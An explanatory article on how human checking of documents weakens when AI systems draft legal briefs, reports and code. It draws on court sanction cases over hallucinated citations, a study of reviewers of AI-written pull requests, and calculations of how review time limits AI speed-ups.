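# Keeping human verification in place when AI automates the work it used to accompany

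## How checking used to come with the work

Human verification is the work of confirming that a document, a procedure or a piece of code is right before anyone relies on it. Much of it used to happen during the work itself, before the steps that organisations usually think of as verification, such as an editor's review, a supervisor's approval or a second programmer's inspection. A person who writes from sources has to find and read them, and notices mistakes along the way. Large language models, the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT, can now produce the finished text without anyone doing that reading. A text written wholly or partly by such a system is a draft until someone uses it, and any error still in it at that point is an escaped error.

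Law has the fullest public record of escaped errors, because opponents have a strong reason to look for mistakes in court filings and judges may publish the ones that are found. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of how language models handle missing legal authority, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, which are false material that a model presents as true. Of these, 1,264 date from 2026, and the tracker lists only errors that somebody caught. The total number of AI-written filings is harder to estimate. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reports that in a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the AI-generated text that detection software flagged rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

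### A brief written by hand

Suppose a junior lawyer has to write a brief, a written argument for a judge, on a narrow point of California law. A customer is suing an insurance company and wants to see its claims adjusters' internal notes. The company says the notes are privileged, meaning protected as confidential legal communications, and the lawyer has to argue that they are not.

She starts with research. Bloomberg Law, which sells a legal research service, describes the usual order as reading general guides for background, searching for decisions, reading those decisions in full, and then writing. She opens a dozen cases and discards most of them. One she keeps is *National Steel Products Co. v. Superior Court*, from 1985. She finds a sentence on page 483 saying that courts construe privilege strictly because it suppresses relevant facts. She copies it, notes the page, and writes a sentence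 of her own that claims no more than the opinion supports.

A second lawyer then checks the brief against the cases, which lawyers call cite-checking. Boston College's *Resources for Research Assistants*, a law library guide, separates checking for style (the format of the citation) from checking for substance (whether the author reports the source accurately). The second lawyer turns to page 483, finds the sentence and considers whether it supports the argument. A partner reads the whole brief for its reasoning, and someone signs it.

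The firm would have named the cite-check and the partner's reading as review, but the junior lawyer had already done several checks that no procedure listed. She knew the case existed because she had had it on her screen. The quotation was accurate because she had copied it, and the cases she read and rejected had shown her what the other side would cite. These were built-in checks, which happened as a by-product of doing the work by hand and were never a separate step. Ehrlich (2026), a California appellate specialist, writes of quotations in *How AI introduces errors into your documents* that "the act of extraction was the verification".

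As a result, the cite-check could be fairly light. According to Ehrlich, it confirmed that a case existed, was still good law and generally supported the point, and it guarded against slips by someone who had read the case. In *Adopt a Consistent Cite-Checking Approach* (2014), IMLA warned municipal lawyers that after several people had altered a brief, it was hard to remember which citations anyone had checked thoroughly. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson ran an AI checker over excerpts from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and found more than ten citation typos that the human authors had missed. Typos are roughly what one would expect from people who had the source in front of them. Made-up citations also occurred in those years, but Liu and colleagues describe them as rare.

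Magazines separated the second reading from the writing and paid for it as its own job. Kim Cross, in a guide for Nieman Storyboard (2025), tells writers to footnote a manuscript as they go, so that a checker can trace each statement to its source. The checkers Cross describes then phone the people in the story and ask for recordings and transcripts. At The New Yorker, new checkers print out the article and underline all the facts, which means underlining almost every word. They also look for gaps. Canby, who ran the department, told the Columbia Journalism Review that checkers speak up when an argument has "egregious missing ingredients". Newspapers leave much of this work to the reporter and the copy desk. Law firms were closer to newspapers, in that much of their checking happened while someone was writing.

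### The same brief from an AI system

The insurance brief is real, though nobody wrote it in the way just described. The case is *Lacey v. State Farm*, and the facts come from a sanctions order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to manage the dispute over documents, wrote the order. A lawyer at one of the plaintiff's two law firms used several AI tools to generate an outline with legal research and sent it to the other firm. Lawyers there worked the material into the brief without knowing or asking whether it came from AI. As far as Wilner could establish, nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way.

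*National Steel Products* was among them. The brief contained a long quotation from page 489 about insurers' internal memoranda, strongly in the plaintiff's favour. The opinion contains no such passage.

Unlike in the junior lawyer's week, nobody searched the case law for these points, so nobody came across the decisions that went the other way. Nobody read *National Steel Products* before there was a sentence about it, copied the quotation from the page, or trimmed a claim to fit what the court had held. That reading had been part of drafting and was on no checklist, so nothing looked undone when it stopped. The cite-check was the only part of the reading that had a name, and the lawyers skipped it. Had they done it, the job would have been different from before, because the second lawyer would have been the first person to open the case.

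Some AI tools now retrieve real opinions from a legal database before they write. Ehrlich grants that this reduces the risk of wholly invented cases, but points out that the model can still misdescribe a retrieved case or make up a quotation from it. Even with retrieval, no person has read the opinion, so the gap in checking remains.

### Drafting, review, source verification and sign-off

Drafting, review, source verification and sign-off are easy to confuse. Drafting produces the text. In review, a reviewer who did not produce the draft examines it. Source verification means opening the source behind a statement and confirming that it exists and supports what the draft says. In sign-off, a named person, the signer, puts on record that they approve one version of the work for use and take responsibility for it. A reviewer can read every line attentively without verifying any sources, and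 a signer can approve a draft without reviewing it or verifying its sources.

One person can do several of these, since they are acts rather than jobs. A lawyer who practises alone researches, writes, checks and signs. So does a person who goes to court without a lawyer, and Williams notes that in New York the duties attached to a signature bind such people too. In a large firm, different people do these acts, and one act may end up being nobody's responsibility.

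That happened in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) sets out sworn accounts of how lawyers prepared two motions that contained five bad citations between them. One lawyer wrote the first draft of each motion and later signed and filed it. A supervising partner reviewed both and added citations he had got from ChatGPT, which made him the drafter of those passages. The head of the practice group scanned one of the motions on a Sunday night, looking mainly at the facts and headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. The signer checked the partner's additions for grammar and typing errors, but told the court that he did not typically check citations his supervisors had added. The motions went through drafting, review and sign-off, but nobody checked the new citations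 against their sources.

The head of the group explained that, by custom, whoever added an authority was expected to have checked it, and the others did not check it again. The custom seems to have worked. The firm later paid outside counsel to review more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases in which these lawyers had appeared since April 2023. The review found no other invented citations, and no real sources cited for points they had no bearing on. The custom was sound as long as adding a citation meant that somebody had read the case. Often that was the author of an earlier brief, since the senior lawyers took most of what they added from previous filings. Nobody had done that reading for the citations the partner got from ChatGPT.

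Even proposals for repairing the process tend not to distinguish opening the sources from the rest of the review. National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026), an opinion piece, says legal AI tools should provide for attorney review, explicit approval, visible attribution and a preserved record. It doesn't list opening the sources separately, so that step would have to be part of "attorney review", where the Alabama lawyers assumed it was happening.

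### What can be wrong in a draft

Liu and colleagues sort false legal citations into five categories, from cases that do not exist to cases that do not support the point. Williams distinguishes more broadly between errors of commission, which appear in the text, and errors of omission, which do not. To cover work outside the courts as well, it is enough to distinguish an invented source, a real source that does not support the claim, an altered quotation, a wrong figure and an omission. One document can contain several of these. Charlotin's running database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous.

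The *Lacey* brief cited an invented case, *Booth v. Allstate*, which supposedly held that an insurer cannot use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. Wilner searched for it by reference and by name and concluded that it did not exist. Other kinds of authority can be invented too. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written Chinese legal research reports, one report relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation" that the checking system could not match to any real legal document. Reading the draft will rarely expose such an invention. Wilner wrote that the authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked them up. A lawyer's memory is not much protection either, because newer models tend to cite less well-known cases. Liu and colleagues found that the oldest ChatGPT models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations each, while for GPT-4o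 models the median fell as low as 105. A database search will usually settle whether the source exists, without anyone having to read it.

When a citation names a real source but makes a false claim about it, a checker has to read the source to catch the error. In a Pennsylvania case that Liu and colleagues describe, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content of a defamatory statement. The case exists, but it does not address that question. Verma (2026) argues in *Is this Citation on Point?* that such errors matter more as invented citations become easier to catch. The reasoning is sound, because a hurried checker who finds the case in a database marks the citation as checked.

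Verma also reproduces an altered quotation from a real filing. The case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, is genuine and the citation is correct, but the quoted words, about a lawyer's duty to supervise being "nondelegable", are not in the opinion. The error is hard to notice because the words are close to what the court might have said. Ehrlich says he nearly filed a brief containing a fabricated quotation. The brief had already cited the same case accurately twice, and by the third mention he had stopped checking. He found the fabrication when he compared the brief with the opinion one last time. He thinks expertise makes such errors harder to see, because a practised reader fills in what should be on the page. This is one practitioner's experience and not a measurement, but Wilner's experience is consistent with it.

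A wrong figure may be a date, a sum of money or a page number. When Wilner questioned the *National Steel Products* passage, the lawyers replaced it with a genuine sentence from page 483 of the opinion but left the old page number, 489. Wilner considered wrong page numbers a mild fault. Ehrlich warns that a model can make worse errors, such as changing a contract's dollar amount or swapping plaintiff and defendant between one version of a document and the next. A reader can notice a wrong figure without opening another document only if it clashes with another figure in the same draft or is obviously absurd.

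Opening every cited source will not reveal omissions. Williams mentions a New York judge who sees AI-written filings that omit binding decisions of the state's appellate courts. A specialist may notice from earlier reading that a famous case is missing. Otherwise, Williams says, the only way to find what was left out is to redo the work. The junior lawyer used to catch some omissions by reading cases that were later discarded, and even a thorough cite-check does not replace that reading.

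A careful reader who has only the draft can therefore find only a limited range of problems, such as contradictions, weak reasoning and bad prose. Even a mistake that anyone could have seen reached the judge in one version of the *Lacey* brief, which had the stray typing "PPage dfsadffor" near the end of the *National Steel Products* quotation.

Producing a text no longer requires anyone to read the sources, and courts, firms and researchers disagree about who should now check what. Some want the signer to open every source. Others would match the depth of checking to how serious a mistake would be. A third view is that software should check first and send people only what it cannot settle. A fourth would make the organisation responsible for providing reviewers' time, limiting the volume of drafts and testing whether the review works.

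## Why review steps disappear once drafting is automated

Organisations that start using AI to write drafts often end up checking less, though few decide to. One explanation is that people stop doing the reading that drafting required, and nobody notices that this reading was a check. Another is that review becomes the most time-consuming part of the job that remains, so people who are short of time cut it. Reviewers who have approved many drafts without trouble may also look less closely at the next one. All of these can happen in the same office, but they need different fixes. A firm that has lost the reading done during drafting has to create a new review step, while a firm whose reviewers are overloaded or inattentive already has the step but gets little from it.

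### The built-in check goes unnoticed

An invented example shows how much can depend on reading that nobody counts as review. Suppose a report would contain 100 errors if its writer never opened a source, but the writer does read the sources and removes 90 of them. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors in front of her then finds seven of the remaining ten, leaving three. Now suppose an AI system writes the report with the same 100 errors, and nobody reads the sources. The same reviewer still catches 70%, but she now misses 30 errors.

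| Invented example | A person drafts from the sources | An AI system drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if nobody reads the sources | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the drafter's reading removes | 90 | 0 |
| Errors that reach the reviewer | 10 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer finds (70%) | 7 | 70 |
| Escaped errors | 3 | 30 |

The reviewer would have to catch 97% of the errors to bring the number that escape back down to three. Within the organisation, the change could look like an improvement, because she now makes 70 corrections to a report where she used to make seven, and the 30 errors she misses go unnoticed unless someone finds them later.

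The assumptions could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. An AI system might make far fewer mistakes than a person who never opened a source. If its draft contained only ten errors, the same reviewer would miss three and the organisation would have lost nothing. But the reviewer probably wouldn't keep catching 70% of errors. She used to look for slips by someone who had read the sources. Now she also has to find invented cases and altered quotations, and she has ten times as many errors to find in the same number of hours.

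Apart from hypothetical examples, the evidence comes mostly from court cases. *Johnson v. Dunn* is the most useful of these because the Alabama firm's other filings offer a comparison. The firm customarily trusted whoever added a citation, and no fabricated citations had got through until a partner took citations from ChatGPT. But one firm cannot show how common this is, and courts seldom hear about drafts in which a reviewer caught the problem in time.

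### Review becomes the largest remaining cost

An organisation that knows it has lost a check may still be reluctant to add a new one. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how checking limits the time AI saves. Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With an AI system, the worker spends P minutes giving instructions, L minutes waiting for the draft and V minutes checking it. The worker can then finish at most H ÷ (P + L + V) times faster, however good the draft is. The part of a job that a tool cannot speed up limits the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

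Lijo applies the formula to GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI compares its models with industry experts. An expert needs 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a finished one, while GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Drafting and review together take 113.5 minutes, so the speedup is at most about 3.6 times. The roughly 100-fold speedup that OpenAI had announced for leading models includes only the model's time.

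The ceiling assumes that the expert accepts every draft as it stands. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's own in only 39% of cases. If the expert had to redo the other 61% from scratch, the process would be 1.12 times faster than working by hand. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a better one could raise this figure much more than the ceiling. Unless review also became quicker, even perfect, instant drafts would raise the ceiling only to 3.7 times.

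In the best case, review takes 109 of the remaining 113.5 minutes, or 96%, so a manager who wants more than a 3.6-fold speed-up has almost nothing else to cut. Cutting review from 109 minutes to 20 would raise the speed-up to more than 16-fold, and the timesheet wouldn't show any errors the expert would have found in the other 89 minutes.

Lijo makes the same point with two imaginary analysts who receive the same AI-written page of company figures, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the page with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the page, is satisfied with it and finishes in six minutes without checking the figures. An employer who measures only time will prefer the second analyst, and Lijo writes that "not checking is the most common way of saving" time.

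Lijo uses the 109 minutes that GDPval's graders took to judge an output as a stand-in for review time, but verifying every source in a long document could take longer. The calculation also shows only that people have a reason to cut review. Some of the better evidence on whether they do cut it comes from patent offices.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reports research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Greater experience probably doesn't explain this, because even if it reduced the need to search, it should have improved their decisions. Their mistakes tended to be approvals. An examiner needs a reason to refuse an application, and finding one takes time. A reviewer of an AI draft is in a similar position, since they approve the draft when a short look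 turns up nothing wrong.

AI drafting can reduce the time reviewers have for each item, even if nobody shortens the review, because it increases the number of items. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), which found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Unless reviewer hours grow at the same rate, each application or paper gets less attention. Naito notes that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Peer review failed to stop these papers, but the figure has no earlier year for comparison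 and doesn't show that overload was the cause.

Evidence from inside companies is thinner. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, describes colleagues with no expertise in a subject who use AI to generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, then send it to an expert for a "sanity check". The expert needs hours to read, correct and rewrite it. Tate and Yang say that the person who created a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". Some burn out and leave, and Tate and Yang warn that their replacements may be junior staff who are readier to trust AI text and sign it off quickly. The article is a comment piece that draws on an industry panel and has no sample or method, so the 80/20 split is an impression. But it suggests a mechanism that the patent research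 cannot. The person who generates the report saves days and the expert does the extra work, so the person generating it has little reason to care how long the review takes.

Review can also lapse when people want to check the AI's work but lack the time. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four people from different teams at a two-day hackathon in central Europe in September 2025. None of the teams had rules about AI, yet all four participants said they wanted to check or adjust what it produced before using it. One student normally asked an AI system for small pieces of code and worked each into the program by hand, which served as a built-in check. Under the deadline, the student accepted much larger pieces and afterwards worried about being unable to "explain every little thing".

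Lack of time was not the only obstacle to review. A software engineer on another team, doing data science for the first time, often could not tell whether the AI system was doing the right thing, although in familiar work the engineer could see when it was hallucinating. More time would not have helped much with this problem. The interviews covered four volunteers from one hackathon, an extreme case of time pressure, so they cannot show how programmers in general behave. But they are evidence against the idea that review disappears mainly because people stop caring about it.

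### Habituation

The largest study of reviewers over time comes from software. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed people who reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that AI agents had written for public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, which gave them 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They then compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

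Between the first tenth of reviewers' records and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and explicit requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews had comments but no verdict. Reviewers also wrote 28% fewer words and left 22% fewer inline comments, which are attached to a particular line of code (0.79 per review, down from 1.01).

Those approval figures compare the earliest and latest parts of the record. When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record in half, approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second, a smaller change but still far more than chance would produce. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

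A general rise in leniency is unlikely to explain why reviewers approved more of the agents' changes. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human changes and 30.7% of the agents' changes. By June, the approval rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents' changes. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human changes. The comparison uses monthly totals and doesn't follow individual reviewers, because too few had reviewed enough of both kinds of code.

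The study's main weakness is that it does not rule out that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues examined four agents separately, and all four received updates during 2025, but the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it, and approvals of human code would not have risen with it.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation for several reasons. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so the work was not getting simpler in that respect, though size is a poor measure of quality. They also estimated how much each reviewer's approvals depended on the number of reviews that person had done and how much on the date. Experience mattered and the date hardly did, whereas the date should have mattered if better agents were the explanation. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and half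 of the 400 reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which leaves very little data for separating the two effects.

Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left about half a comment fewer per review, while those whose approval rate held steady commented about as much as before. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect just as deeply, though I doubt that this follows.

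Trust gives reviewers a reason to inspect less. But if the code contained fewer problems, reviewers would comment less and approve more even if they were just as attentive, because a comment usually records a problem they found.

The same data would also fit if reviewers simply had too little time. The median wait between the opening of a change and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues think reflects a longer queue, not slower reading. A reviewer with a growing backlog may well approve more and write less, even while staying alert. Yu and colleagues' own explanation is habituation under a growing workload. The study is good evidence that reviewers approved more and wrote less as they gained experience with AI code, but much weaker evidence of why.

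### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

In April 2026, review failed at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the oldest law firms in the United States, even though the firm had money, written rules and a second check. It was representing liquidators appointed by a British Virgin Islands court to take charge of companies linked to the Prince Group. On 9 April, the firm filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan, asking for temporary protection of the companies' assets and the power to demand documents.

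Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented companies opposing the motion, spotted errors in it. Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, learned of them on Thursday 16 April, phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank the firm and apologise, and wrote to the judge, Martin Glenn, on Saturday. In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), he admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and described the safeguards that should have prevented them.

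Lawyers at the firm had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had done so. In the training, the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and warned that failing to verify AI output independently breached its policy. The office manual also required them to check every answer and citation from an AI program. Dietderich wrote that the people preparing the motion had not followed these policies. The firm's general review of legal citations then missed the AI errors, along with other errors that appeared to be wholly or partly human.

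The letter lists 42 corrections, 21 to the motion and 21 to other papers in the case. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* puts the total at roughly 40, and the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the New York Times counted around three dozen. The corrections range from wrong page numbers to quotations that do not appear in the cases. One removed a statement that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code permits relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without hearing the other side. The companies opposing the motion had objected that the Code does not say this, and anyone could have found the mistake by opening the statute.

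The firm filed a corrected motion on the day of the letter. Glenn held a hearing on 22 April and granted the motion the next day. Glenn's *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* deals with the legal arguments and does not mention AI, the errors or sanctions. It relies on *Soundview Elite*, a case that the original motion had cited with the wrong volume, page and year. The opinion does not show whether Glenn raised the errors at the hearing or dealt with them in a separate order. The court formally recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings in June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

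The loss of a built-in check fits the case fairly well. The firm rechecked its other filings in the case and found mistakes that it did not attribute to AI. It described them as clerical or without substance, apart from one that confused a section of the Code with a procedural rule. The firm's ordinary review had evidently been missing small errors for some time, which did little harm while the author had read the sources. The same review then missed fabricated court quotations. The comparison is rough because the firm itself decided which errors came from AI, and the letter does not label each one.

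Time pressure is also plausible, since this was an emergency motion, but Dietderich did not blame a shortage of time. Showing habituation would require a record of how the reviewers had treated earlier AI drafts, and there is none. Above the Law suggests something in between, that people join the work later and edit more lightly as vendors automate more of it. That is an opinion, and the article acknowledges that nobody outside the firm knows how automated its process was. The letter does not disclose which AI tool was used, how much of the motion it wrote, how long the citation review took, whether the reviewers opened the cases, or whether they knew that AI had been involved. The case shows that written rules and a second review can both fail, but without those facts it cannot settle which explanation is right.

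### When dropping a check is rational

Reviewing less is sometimes the right choice. If a drafter is reliable enough and its mistakes are easy to fix, checking every draft takes more effort than fixing the errors later. A reviewer who notices this and moves on to riskier work is doing the job well.

Lijo reports an experiment in which one AI model wrote short briefs of figures from company filings and a stronger model reviewed them. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a test on 20 of them, the reviewing model checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. At the prices Lijo had set for checking and for mistakes, about 67 clean drafts would have justified skipping the review. Lijo concludes that skipping it was safe, but only because someone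 had counted the errors.

In another part of the experiment, Lijo planted errors in 30% of the drafts but told the reviewing model that the rate was 3%. The model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When Lijo gave it the true rate, none got through. The model had responded sensibly to false information. Lijo cautions that the results are not direct evidence about people, but a human reviewer can also reason well from a mistaken belief about how reliable the drafts are.

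By this standard, most of the code reviewers had little evidence that the agent was reliable. By Lijo's method, 17 clean reviews in a row, the median number in the study by Yu and colleagues, would rule out only an error rate above about 16%. Their early reviews were not even clean, since they approved fewer than a third of the changes. In their defence, they were still doing some review, they may also have relied on automated tests or on what colleagues told them, and a mistake in a public software project is often easy to reverse. But reviewers learn how reliable an agent is by checking its work, so the less they check, the less they can learn from a run of approvals.

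Better data could distinguish rational trust from habituation. Most directly, researchers could have independent experts examine a sample of early and late changes without knowing which were which, or trace the bugs later found in approved code. If approvals rose because the code improved, changes approved late should contain no more faults than those approved early. Researchers could also give the same changes to newcomers and experienced reviewers. If both groups approved them equally often, better code would be the likely reason for the rise.

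If the experienced reviewers approved more, the reason could be their knowledge of the agent's record rather than habituation. Planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, would show whether they were also missing more. Records of reading time and backlog would help distinguish inattention from overload. Even a lower catch rate could be reasonable if real faults were rare and easy to fix. The most revealing evidence would therefore be how reviewers respond to a change in risk. Habituated reviewers would keep approving at much the same rate, whereas reviewers whose trust is based on evidence should look harder after an agent makes a serious mistake, when a new version replaces it, or when a change affects something dangerous such as password handling.

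## The view that the signer must check every source

The strictest rule requires the person who signs a draft to open every source it cites, find the passage it relies on, and confirm that the passage supports the statement in the draft before anyone uses it. The signer must do this however reliable the AI tool has been, and even if a colleague has already done it. Reviewers usually decide for themselves how closely to check a draft, and the rule removes that choice because they can decide badly when they are busy or when the last dozen drafts were clean. American courts have come close to imposing this rule on lawyers, and in April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required something similar of a drug manufacturer.

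The signer can catch invented cases by opening each source, and made-up quotations by looking for the quoted passage. To catch a real case cited for a point it does not address, the signer must read the passage with the draft's claim in mind, and even that does not reveal what the draft left out.

### Reasons for checking everything

The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) states the rule plainly. Sylvia Noland had worked as a leasing agent at two Los Angeles properties and sued their owners over unpaid wages and commissions. She lost and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, relied on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to prepare the briefs. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, although most of the cases were real.

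The court said it is "a fundamental duty of attorneys to read the legal authorities they cite". It said no court paper should contain a citation, from AI or anywhere else, that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. Mostafavi said he had not known that AI tools could invent authorities. The court believed him but still ordered him to pay $10,000.

One argument for such a strict rule is that a signer cannot tell by eye which citations need checking. Mostafavi's brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real decision, on why the law restricts repeated motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial). The quotation reads like ordinary judicial prose, but the opinion never mentions summary judgment. The defendants' lawyers had every reason to look for mistakes, yet they seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them, so a signer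 may not be able to rely on an opponent to catch errors.

Fabricated citations may also be most common where they do the most damage. The California Court of Appeal quoted a bankruptcy court's observation that AI tools are more likely to make up authority when little or no real authority fits the request. Lawyers most want support for their weakest points, so a signer who checks a few citations at random could miss the ones the argument depends on. Nobody in the case measured this pattern, but the court's observation is a reason to doubt that errors are spread evenly through a brief.

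A second argument is that a lawyer who skips the reading saves time but imposes the risk of a missed error on people who never agreed to it. Nothing indicated that Noland knew about the fabrications, yet they would have justified dismissing her appeal. The court decided it on the merits instead, and she lost. The judges had to search for cases that did not exist and then research the issues without her lawyer's help. Spending the court's time this way also harms taxpayers and other litigants, some of whom wait years for a decision. A firm deciding how much to check has little reason to consider any of these harms, so supporters of the strict rule do not want to leave the decision to the firm.

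The remaining argument is that when people can delegate a duty, it can easily go undone. The Alabama lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* each assumed that whoever added a citation had read the case. If the signer must read the case regardless, a misunderstanding about who else was supposed to read it does no harm.

### *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*

Such a misunderstanding came before the California Court of Appeal in July 2026. According to extracts from the opinion in Reason, a lawyer named Floyd was finishing the opening brief in Del Biaggio's appeal while in trial on another case. During recesses he used generative AI to add passages with quotations from court decisions. His paralegal had already verified every source in an earlier draft. Floyd said he asked her to verify the additions too. She said that "based on a brief exchange" she believed he had done so himself. The filed brief contained fictitious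 quotations on central points, including words attributed to the California Supreme Court from 26 years earlier.

Floyd argued that a sound system had failed once. His office's protocols required a person to verify all AI output against primary sources, and he said they followed the State Bar's guidance. Justice Jeremy Goldman, writing for the court, answered that the plan "would have been inappropriate even if it had not gone awry". The guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output before it goes to a court, and Floyd had never intended to read the cases himself or have another lawyer read them. The court thought that Floyd's being busy with a trial made it worse to leave the paralegal to verify what he had written about cases he had apparently never seen.

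The guidance Goldman quoted is the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version. The State Bar's *Ethics & Technology Resources* dates its approval to 14 May 2026. Floyd must have filed the brief before then, since he had known about the errors for more than three months by the time of oral argument. The timing probably did not affect the result, because the court also relied on *Noland*.

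The ruling is stricter than the facts required. A paralegal who compared the quotations with the opinions would have seen that they were not there, so Floyd's plan would probably have kept these fabrications out of the brief if it had worked. The better reason to insist on a lawyer is that deciding whether a case supports an argument takes legal judgement, while checking that a quotation appears in an opinion is clerical work.

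Goldman also saw a warning sign in the AI-supplied quotations, which stated exactly the proposition Floyd wanted even though he had not found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. Floyd was best placed to notice this, because a paralegal who had not done that research would have had no reason to be suspicious.

It is less clear how far the duty extends. The court faulted Floyd for not planning to have any lawyer read the cases, which suggests that another lawyer's reading might have been enough. It also said he had to review personally "the principal legal authority" behind his argument, whereas the duty in *Noland* covered any citation. A lawyer who read the main decisions and left a paralegal to check minor references might satisfy *Del Biaggio*, though not the wording of *Noland*.

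Floyd had to pay the court $1,500. Part of the criticism was that he waited until a few days before the hearing to withdraw the misstatements, although he had learned from the other side's sanctions motion that nobody had properly verified the quotations. In the meantime he had told the court only that he regretted "any errors".

### Removing the quotation marks in *Leiske v. Kidd*

A signer who looks only for fabricated words can leave false statements of law in place. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, Will (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes how this happened. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief that their lawyers had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations and invented quotations. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger,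 admitted that he had not verified the citations, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief.

The correction consisted mostly of deleting quotation marks. The brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* doesn't contain that idea; it is about someone using corporate funds for personal benefit. Without the quotation marks, the brief no longer misquoted the case, but it misdescribed it as badly as before. Rollo's side then wrote to the court that the authorities were real and supported the arguments, and complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors privately first. Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer had given a court false citations.

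In her order of 1 July, Will called the duties of candour and reasonable inquiry "nondelegable" and wrote that a lawyer could not meet them by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She required Rollo to explain under oath why the false propositions had remained, and to say whether he had personally reviewed the opinions when he made the correction. He and the firm apologised that month and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

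Will gave her decision on 13 November. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that she found a lack of care and fined the lawyer but not the firm, although the July order had cited a rule that normally makes a firm share responsibility. Inexperience with AI does not explain the lapse, because Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). Brinsa adds that Rollo had given the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. Even if a second lawyer's reading can satisfy the duty, as *Del Biaggio* seems to allow, the signer evidently still has to make sure that it took place.

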